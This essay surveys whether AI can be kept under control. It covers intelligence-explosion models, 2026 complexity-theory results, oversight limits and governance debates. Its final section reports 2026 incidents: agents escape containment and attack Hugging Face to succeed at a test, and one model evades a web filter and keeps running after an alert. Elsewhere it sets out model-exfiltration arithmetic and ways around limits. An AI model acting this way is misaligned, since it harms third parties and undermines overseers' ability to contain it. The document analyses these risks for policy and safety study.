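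These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each improvement is finite, however large, so there can't be a singularity.

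A singularity can occur if each generation of improvement takes less time than the last. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises above every level. Adding the same amount of capability each generation is enough to meet the second condition.

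Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten generations towards zero. An AI agent can revise the software around it in seconds, but better training takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. He expects that progress would speed up as AI took over research, settle into fast exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. That growth could still overwhelm people. If Solomonoff's generations stopped shrinking at one month, computers would become 4,096 times faster every year.

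Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which growth might stop:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unfair game.
- Resources run out. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, and reaching others would take a long time.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible method.
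- Training data may lack information that people never write down.
- The first system in the chain may have some flaw that stops progress even earlier.

Only the first two seem to limit every possible machine. The others apply to a particular technology, dataset or starting point, and somebody might get past them.

Ord himself points out that a slower explosion is not necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times faster, society would have to deal with ten years of progress every year, even though the growth curve kept its ordinary shape.

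### Harder ideas and slow steps

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that there is too little evidence that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous but left the other 10% as slow as before, research would be only ten times faster. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has led to much slower growth in what computers can do.

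The DeepMind researchers reply to Thorstad's point about ideas by citing an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If AI systems could do the same work, a tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power would provide 18 times as many researchers in about 15 months. This slightly overstates the speed, because part of that growth comes from spending more money. Without the extra spending, growth is 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes almost two years. That would still be quick, but artificial researchers would add only more thinking, and they would also have to wait for their experiments. Thorstad's point about slow steps therefore holds up better than his point about ideas.

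Whether returns are diminishing also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord notes that chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, while computing has grown exponentially. But each 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The test for a singularity depends less on this choice, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

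The Google DeepMind paper agrees with Thorstad that sustained growth of the most explosive kind is a strong assumption. But his argument is mainly about speed. If machines took a century instead of a year to far surpass people, people would have more time to prepare, but they would still end up facing equally capable machines.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines self-improvement and harder ideas in one model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

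R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 10%, 60% of that benefit survives, and the next gain becomes 4% harder. Then R = 0.6 × 10 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and improvements amplify one another. If the next gain becomes 12% harder instead, R falls to 0.5 and the effect dies away.

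Burtsev gave his model a fixed ceiling, with human-level AI halfway to it and superintelligence 80% of the way. He then varied only the strength of the feedback, *a*. The values are illustrative and are not estimates.

| Feedback (a) | Years until human-level AI | Years until superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
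| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The ceiling is the same in every row, but people have 72 years to adapt in one and less than six months in another. So people can't work out how much warning they will get just from knowing that growth must stop somewhere. Overseers might also not notice the change in time, because R can rise above 1 well before progress visibly speeds up.

Watching companies one at a time may also not be enough to keep R low. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they have an R of 1.1, although neither would set off an explosion alone.

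Shortages of chips and electricity can slow this down. In another scenario, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that the available power grows by about 28% a year. He starts from the row with a feedback of 3, in which the software takes 11.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the world already has eight times the computing power that human-level AI needs when its software is ready, hardware never becomes the bottleneck. If it has only twice as much, his assumptions imply that hardware stretches the wait to about 15.6 years. With three quarters as much, human-level AI itself arrives a little over a year late, and superintelligence about 18 years after that. A hardware shortage can give people time, but only until someone builds enough hardware or finds a way to need less.

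### The limits that fell in October 2026

The remaining limits concern how many steps a calculation takes. Computer scientists had proved very few of these limits outright. They had mostly worked from a handful of plausible assumptions, showing that if one problem was hard, many others were too. In October 2026, AI disproved several of these assumptions.

One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of n numbers, and nobody had found a substantially faster one. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for n points. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reported that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered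 an algorithm that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the work by less than 2%, even ignoring overhead. Halving the work would take a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. But the assumptions ruled out any such improvement, so even a small one refutes them. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, explains that many results on the difficulty of other problems are now "vacuous". The reasoning from one problem to the next is still correct, but it is no longer evidence that the other problems are hard. Larger gains may follow. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, had found a different fast method that takes only about five pages to explain.

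In October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each disproved a more famous conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the time needed in the worst case is exponential. Both disproofs used algorithms for 3-SAT, the version in which every condition involves at most three variables. Popular AI reported that OpenAI released its proof on 26 October with a public version in Lean.

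Anthropic's algorithm still takes an enormous amount of time, 2 raised to a power that grows only slightly more slowly than n. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this type would beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. The observable universe has only about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, remains plausible. They prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2<sup>n^c</sup> steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. So satisfiability may still be nearly as hard as people thought.

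### New proofs of hardness

AI has also proved that some problems are hard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Suppose a head teacher wants to split a school into two groups so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are apart. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

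This is close to what the DeepMind researchers asked for, a limit that applies even to approximate answers. But it limits only what a method can guarantee for every possible school. A program may do much better on a real school, and 87.8% would probably be enough for someone planning to cause trouble.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The best-known example involves two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids too, the formulas differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly even for large grids. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the proofs rule out any similarly efficient way to calculate permanents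 by addition and multiplication. The number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, though the proofs don't show that it grows exponentially.

Researchers had long regarded this as a warm-up for a harder question, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. The paper from Anthropic says it doesn't settle that question, as 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes. On 28 November, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved. The same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours that AI companies were keeping dangerous results to themselves, but these rumours are not evidence that anyone has an answer.

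Most computer scientists expect that P and NP are different, and proving it would not break any codes. If they turned out to be equal, and somebody found a method fast enough to use, attackers could forge the signatures that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips to check. But overseers could also find safety proofs much more easily, and the small programs that check those proofs would work as well as before. The logician Kurt Gödel described the effect on proofs in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that a machine able to find proofs in a number of steps close to their length could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions.

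Equality between P and NP would change little at first without a usable method, as the new algorithms for 3-SAT show. But the events of October are a warning against relying on unproved limits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) had already pointed out that most encryption in use rests on the belief that it is hard to break, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it.

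### Limits that overseers can set

Lohn expects even an extremely advanced AI to obey proven limits. It can't guess a random password faster than its computing power allows, or send out data faster than its connection can carry it. Overseers can set some of these limits. If a model takes up one terabyte and its only link to the outside carries ten megabits a second, copying the model out takes more than nine days, however intelligent the model is.

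The calculation assumes the model has to send the whole file over that one link. A clever model might compress the file, find another connection or persuade an engineer to carry out a disk. Lohn thinks an AI is more likely to get around a limit by undermining its assumptions in this way than to break the limit itself. A limit is therefore most useful when it depends on few assumptions and overseers can keep checking them. A slow link is useful even if it might fail, because nine days gives overseers time to notice an unusual transfer.

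### Where the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on AI's capability protects people only if it is below the level at which they lose control. Suppose capability starts at the human level, which counts as 1, doubles every year at first, and levels off at 1,000:

dA/dt = 0.693 × A × (1 − A/1,000).

The table shows how long AI would take to reach various levels at which people might lose control, with this ceiling and without any.

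| Level at which people lose control | Time with no ceiling | Time with a ceiling of 1,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 years | 1.00 years | Half a day |
| 10 | 3.32 years | 3.33 years | 5 days |
| 100 | 6.64 years | 6.79 years | 8 weeks |
| 500 | 8.97 years | 9.96 years | 1 year |
| 2,000 | 10.97 years | Never | Permanent |

If people would lose control of a machine ten times as capable as they are, the ceiling gives them five more days. It keeps them in control only if they could still control a machine at 1,000. The 2014 article's argument would therefore have been only slightly weaker if it had accepted that AI has limits, as long as the limits are high.

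A figure such as "1,000 times human level" is a point on a hypothetical scale, since nobody agrees on how to put numbers on intelligence. The level at which people lose control isn't fixed, because restricting what a model can do or improving oversight would raise it. It might even be below human level, because people can lose control of less clever machines if the machines act too fast or if too much depends on them.

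The same comparison also counts against pessimists, because control wouldn't have to fail even if AI had no ceiling at all. Some kinds of unlimited capability are harmless. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making them. That might mean only that it gets full marks on one kind of task. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose to a machine, however much it improves at everything else. A machine whose goals reliably matched people's, and which accepted correction, could become more capable without becoming harder to control.

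Overseers may improve as well. Suppose each new AI system is 100 Elo points ahead of the AI that oversees it, and both keep improving forever at the same rate. If guarding and escaping are evenly matched, the overseer wins 36% of the time in every generation. If guarding has an 800-point advantage, the overseer wins 98% of the time, however capable the two become. Even a 2% risk adds up over many generations, so this safety isn't permanent. But the risk in this calculation depends on the gap, the guard's advantage and the number of attempts, and none of these depends on whether AI capability has a ceiling.

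## 2023 to 2025: Whether human institutions can hold power over more capable systems

In practice, AI is overseen by companies that answer to investors, regulators with limited budgets and courts with backlogs. Calculations about oversight usually treat the overseer as a single player trying to win. In July 2023, Russell's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee described his research as asking how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He told the senators that this was not a purely technological question and that regulation had a huge role to play.

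### Russell's rules

Russell wanted AI companies to have to show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and sandwiches must. Food experts had told him that sandwiches face far more rules than AI does. He accepted that a company that couldn't show its system was safe would be unable to sell it.

He admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival. Regulators couldn't prescribe a safe design either, as they do for standard nuclear reactors, because nobody had one. He compared the existing ways of making models safer, including training on human feedback, to a reactor that leaks all the time and often explodes. He therefore proposed some minimum requirements, which he called necessary but not sufficient:

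- Governments would license AI providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs.
- A provider would have to withdraw a system immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers or gave guidance on biological weapons.
- Every provider would need an effective way to terminate a system and all its copies, and would have to use it on detecting something like self-replication.
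- A new federal agency would write rules faster than Congress can pass laws.
- Computers would eventually run only software that carries its own proof of safety, which is also what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that year.

The rules about withdrawal and termination work while the provider still controls the system. Once a system has copied itself onto strangers' computers, the provider can terminate only the copies it can find. Russell thought it "essentially impossible" to police the spread of software. He had more hope for policing chips, because only a few producers can make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

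His case for acting early didn't depend on AI having no limits. In 2023 he thought that more data and computing power probably wouldn't produce human-level AI without several new ideas. But he recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

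### Who would switch it off?

Suppose a hospital's AI system has a perfect off-switch. The nurse who notices a problem isn't allowed to use it. The manager who is allowed to use it would have to cancel a week of operations. The regulator could order a shutdown only after proving harm in court, which takes two years. So the system may keep running even though it can be switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points to a less visible version of this problem, in which a person formally approves decisions without being able to evaluate them. The paper therefore treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines.

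Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that legal tools such as licensing, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability". They depend on the state's power to compel obedience, but a superintelligence might predict and frustrate any attempt to limit it, or manipulate the officials involved.

This is a strong objection to rules that apply to the machine, but most of the proposed rules apply to companies, which can be fined and whose directors can be imprisoned. Even a company that fears the law may take too much risk, though, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. And if the accident is a permanent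 loss of control, there may be no court left to collect the damages. Penalties are therefore useful mainly as a deterrent, and a licence, which a company needs before it acts, is better suited to irreversible harm than a fine.

Chesterman also warns against making AI systems themselves legally liable, an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017 under the term "electronic persons". A company could then tell people harmed by its AI system to claim damages from the system, which owns nothing.

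### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that any of this would work on a superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says human control is meaningful only if people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Like Vinge, he argues that a superintelligence would be faster than people and better at strategy, and that competition would weaken their safeguards. He also makes a more distinctive argument that applies even to a perfectly loyal machine.

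He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Even when she is awake, she has only 48 minutes to think about each 40-hour week of the company's work. Jack Clark of Anthropic explains in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) that well-meaning staff find ways around an executive who is hardly ever available, until the company runs itself without anyone having rebelled. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive".

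Aguirre's company analogy improves on Vinge's story of the prisoner in the house, because nobody in the company needs to want to escape. It still assumes that the company keeps running while the CEO sleeps, though she could make it wait, as Vinge's masters could. Shareholders may vote only once a year and rarely think about the business, but they also keep some control through auditors, budgets and the power to dismiss the managers. However, auditors and courts work at roughly the same speed as managers. An auditor fast enough for Aguirre's company would have to be an AI too, and it would also need oversight.

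A loyal machine poses difficulties besides speed. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give sensible instructions even to a superintelligence that wanted to follow them. Ants with a human servant could perhaps ask for sugar, but they couldn't judge a plan to drain the field they live in.

Aguirre concludes that superintelligent agents would take power from their owners instead of giving it to them. A drill's owner still decides how to use it, but an agent that runs a supply chain also makes the decisions, and its owner may eventually know too little to take them back. Aguirre therefore considers the race to superintelligence self-defeating, because it would only determine who releases an uncontrollable power into the world.

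If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to race, which would weaken the rivalry in Dung's argument. Many don't believe it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One expects the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the rest, one expects humanity to lose control of it, and one expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. The first two groups largely agree about how fast AI will develop but disagree about whether its operators can control it. A government that expects to keep control has a reason to race even if it is mistaken.

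Aguirre accepts that developers might be able to control advanced AI by building formally verified systems and expanding their capability very gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of the industry's priorities.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a superintelligence and without any AI disobeying an order. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies have always needed workers and customers, and governments have always needed taxpayers, so this dependence is easy to overlook.

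Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, so they buy less, and the economy produces less of what they want. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs that AI will soon do, which makes them easier to replace. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and may have better tools for influencing what they think. The companies that profit from these changes can spend the money on lobbying for more of them.

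Aligning each AI system with its owner doesn't prevent this, because a system that maximises its company's profits as intended still contributes to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

At first people might not suffer at all. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from an absolute one, in which they can't meet basic needs. A relative loss can lead to an absolute one when people have to compete for scarce resources. If a family's income doubles while AI companies bid up the price of land tenfold, the family can afford only a fifth as much land as before.

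Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a rough test of the argument about taxes. Several of them give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need its people's work may still answer to them if strong institutions are already in place. But even an oil state needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI could remove that dependence too.

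*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving while the systems that support it decay. Advanced chips depend on stable trade, reliable electricity and customers with money, so a collapsing society might stop producing better AI. This is a good criticism of scenarios of general collapse, but it is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which output keeps rising and AI companies increasingly sell to each other.

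### The case for stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects a quicker end. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) begins with much the same premise as the 2014 article, that AI has no ceiling at the human level. In Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. Engineers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains.

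MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. It therefore expects human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made this argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The argument depends heavily on AI having the wrong goals, and Russell explained in his testimony one way a model might acquire them. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, to win office or to get somebody to marry them. A model may learn these purposes along with the words. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged the journalist Kevin Roose at length to leave his wife. Russell warned that nobody could find out what objectives such a model had.

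Sydney is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, but weak evidence for MIRI's conclusion of extinction, which requires goals that last and that people can't correct. Microsoft limited conversations to five prompts, and Russell described such goals as "modes" that a conversation can switch on. The same model might argue opposite sides of a question with different users.

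A wide gap in intelligence is less central to pessimism about AI than the 2014 article might suggest. *Why They Disagree*, which breaks well-known speakers' opinions into chains of reasoning, groups 14 chains from 12 speakers under the fear of a misaligned superintelligence. It finds only six chains, from four speakers, in which the intelligence gap itself makes AI uncontrollable.

MIRI's forecast is also conditional on present methods and understanding, which may improve. MIRI wants governments to stop development in the meantime because it expects the first failure to be final, leaving no chance to learn from it.

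### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these arguments start from a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They believe that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

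They reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, partly because they doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines climb past people. Biology also doesn't fix what people can do, since people keep acquiring better tools. An example from Russell's testimony supports their view. Some Go programs had ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human player, so by the Elo formula that player should win about three games in a thousand. Yet Russell's group showed that an average player could beat such a program by using an odd but legal style, so greater intelligence didn't guarantee a win. The example is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on the program, and developers can train a system to deal with a weakness once they know about it.

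Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its position allows it to bring about. A model that could plan a perfect bank robbery has no power over a bank until somebody gives it money, accounts or a connection to the bank's computers. People can therefore let capability grow and still decide how much power to give AI systems.

Other industries already use the tools for this. Audits and monitoring show what a system is doing. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires, so one that schedules appointments can't read medical records. A fail-safe puts equipment into a harmless state when something breaks, as a lift's brakes close if the cable snaps. A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when it passes a limit. Regulators tightened such limits on stock trading after the Flash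 Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

They think there will be time to put these controls in place, because a new method has to become a product and people have to change how they work before it has much effect. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, because it isn't safe to let a car learn from crashes.

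Narayanan and Kapoor found that in medicine, policing and other areas where mistakes can do serious harm, organisations mostly still use statistical methods that are decades old. They give the example of a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

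The sepsis tool is an awkward example for them because hospitals were already using it when its failure was discovered. Caution slowed the spread of AI in medicine overall but didn't keep this product out. The Flash Crash shows a related weakness. Regulators improved the rules after an accident from which the market recovered. Institutions usually learn this way, and it works as long as the accidents are survivable.

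### What each side makes of the other

Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to wear down the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that unreliable AI is costly, and that regulators can and must step in where mistakes matter. Airlines compete fiercely but still maintain their aircraft, because those that don't face legal penalties and lose passengers. The outcome depends on whether the company that takes the risk also suffers the harm, which is less likely when the harm is slow, shared or global.

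They also disagree about how much time institutions will have. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that faster progress would force the world to make major decisions far more quickly than its institutions are designed to. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such scenarios. They accept that AI methods can improve suddenly, so the mathematical proofs of October 2026 don't refute them. They claim that methods do little harm or good until people deploy them. But a company that lets its newest model do research on its own computers has already deployed it, without waiting for customers or regulators. Harm also doesn't require wide adoption, since one careless laboratory or determined attacker may be enough to cause it.

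oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026 on the newsletter site Substack, thinks the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She calls technical progress on alignment urgent and so rejects the claim that control needs no breakthroughs, though she allows that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different complaint. Its author reads Narayanan's comments as allowing a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is simply the wrong word for that.

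Narayanan and Kapoor have held to their position. According to the newsletter version of their essay, they added a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book. In slides for a talk based on the project, Narayanan again stresses the gap between an impressive model and a useful product. MIRI hasn't softened its position either. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, its head, Malo Bourgon, discussed whether chip tracking, inspections and a US-China agreement could provide more time.

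Narayanan and Kapoor think the pessimists' drastic policies, meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence, would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A rule that let only a few licensed companies hold powerful models, for instance, would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to those companies' mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing societies to withstand attacks and accidents no matter who has the technology.

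This is a serious drawback, but their forecast doesn't show that it outweighs the risk, because they describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. A homeowner's median forecast for next year is that the house won't burn down, but buying insurance is still sensible. Insurance can cost too much, though, so anyone who favours a ban has to count the chance that it leads to lasting abuses of power, as well as the medicines and other benefits it delays.

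### A ban until there is consensus

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. As Chesterman quotes it, the ban should stay until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". By late 2025, about 68,000 people had signed, including Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

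The first condition makes doubt a reason to stop. Experts' estimates of the risk of losing control differ enormously, and nobody can show who is right. This uncertainty lets a company go ahead if a regulator has to prove that its system is dangerous, but stops the company if it has to prove that the system is controllable. Supporters of the ban can therefore argue from uncertainty alone, without relying on Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible.

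Russell had asked for a similar burden of proof in 2023, but he wanted companies to meet it before they deployed or sold a system. The Statement applies it to development, which makes sense if a system might escape from the laboratory. This also makes the proof harder to provide, because scientists can't test a superintelligence they aren't allowed to build. They would have to reach consensus from theory, formal proofs or experiments on weaker systems. The ban might never end if they insisted on a guarantee. To accept good odds instead, they would first have to agree on a number, which the Statement doesn't give. It also doesn't specify how to measure public support, or in which countries.

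Chesterman raises more practical objections to a prohibition. It may drive the work underground or abroad, states fear missing out on AI's benefits, and the law can't easily define how intelligent is too intelligent. He also cites the bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons as encouraging precedents. These technologies are easier to define than superintelligence, and none is likely to be nearly as profitable for its owner.

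In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's governance team give some idea of how governments might carry out a ban. Their proposed agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI capability while letting people keep using today's safe AI applications.

One way to define the forbidden zone is by computing power, which inspectors can measure. In his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggested banning any model that takes more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train or runs at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, until an international agreement lifts the cap. Below the cap, the most capable and autonomous systems would need government approval before training and a safety case before release.

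Such a cap is clear, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Carlsmith estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. On that estimate, Aguirre's limit on running speed would allow one model to match the computing power of 100,000 brains, if its software were as efficient as the brain's. Aguirre expected algorithms to improve and proposed letting the international agency lower the cap in response. The agency would have to learn of each improvement in time, but companies usually keep their best methods secret.

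## 2026: What happened when companies and governments tried to keep control

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that works through tasks by itself using software tools, got around the restrictions on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and so couldn't respond until then. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

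*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) criticises OpenAI for apparently leaving officials uninformed for weeks. During that time, only OpenAI could have stopped the agent. The delay did little damage because the agent took little of value. If it had copied patients' records, nobody could have made them private again.

The agent and the systems in the other 2026 incidents were far from superintelligent. But they were working on real computers while companies and governments tried to control them, so the incidents are a better test of control than a game of Mafia between chatbots.

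### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did more harm in July. The company was testing them in an environment it considered "highly isolated". They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because this was a way to do well on the test. The attack compromised accounts on four services. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, stopped the tests, and worked out the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

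*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the recorded reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of the task but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent can reason like this without hating anyone or wanting power. Russell's coffee robot would resist its owner for a similar reason, because obeying would mean failing at the task.

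The newsletter Transformer called the attack a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control. It would probably count as mild on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, since OpenAI ended it and no permanent disaster followed. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for the test, so the attack is better evidence about containment than about how the model normally behaves. But Transformer points out that AI companies do run models without those safeguards internally.

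The outside investigators who examined the attack afterwards had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Researchers had studied the use of imperfect AI to check other AI mostly in experiments, but here investigators needed it to find out what had happened in a real attack.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and put more resources into safety. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

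### An alarm that worked and a switch that didn't

On 20 September OpenAI was training another model to answer research questions by searching the web. As a precaution, OpenAI gave the model only a stored copy of the web to search. The model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and used the gap to consult a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut down the run automatically, but it didn't. According to TechSpot, the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

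Wiener had worried that people would notice a problem too late to act on it. In this case they noticed quickly, but the model kept going. The harm was trivial because the model only asked a chatbot for help. A model trying to escape permanently would have used the time to try to send itself out. Over a link of ten megabits a second, a one-terabyte model could send out just over 1% of itself in two hours and 48 minutes. Over a link a hundred times faster, it could send out everything. The unintended gap in the filter may not have let through nearly that much.

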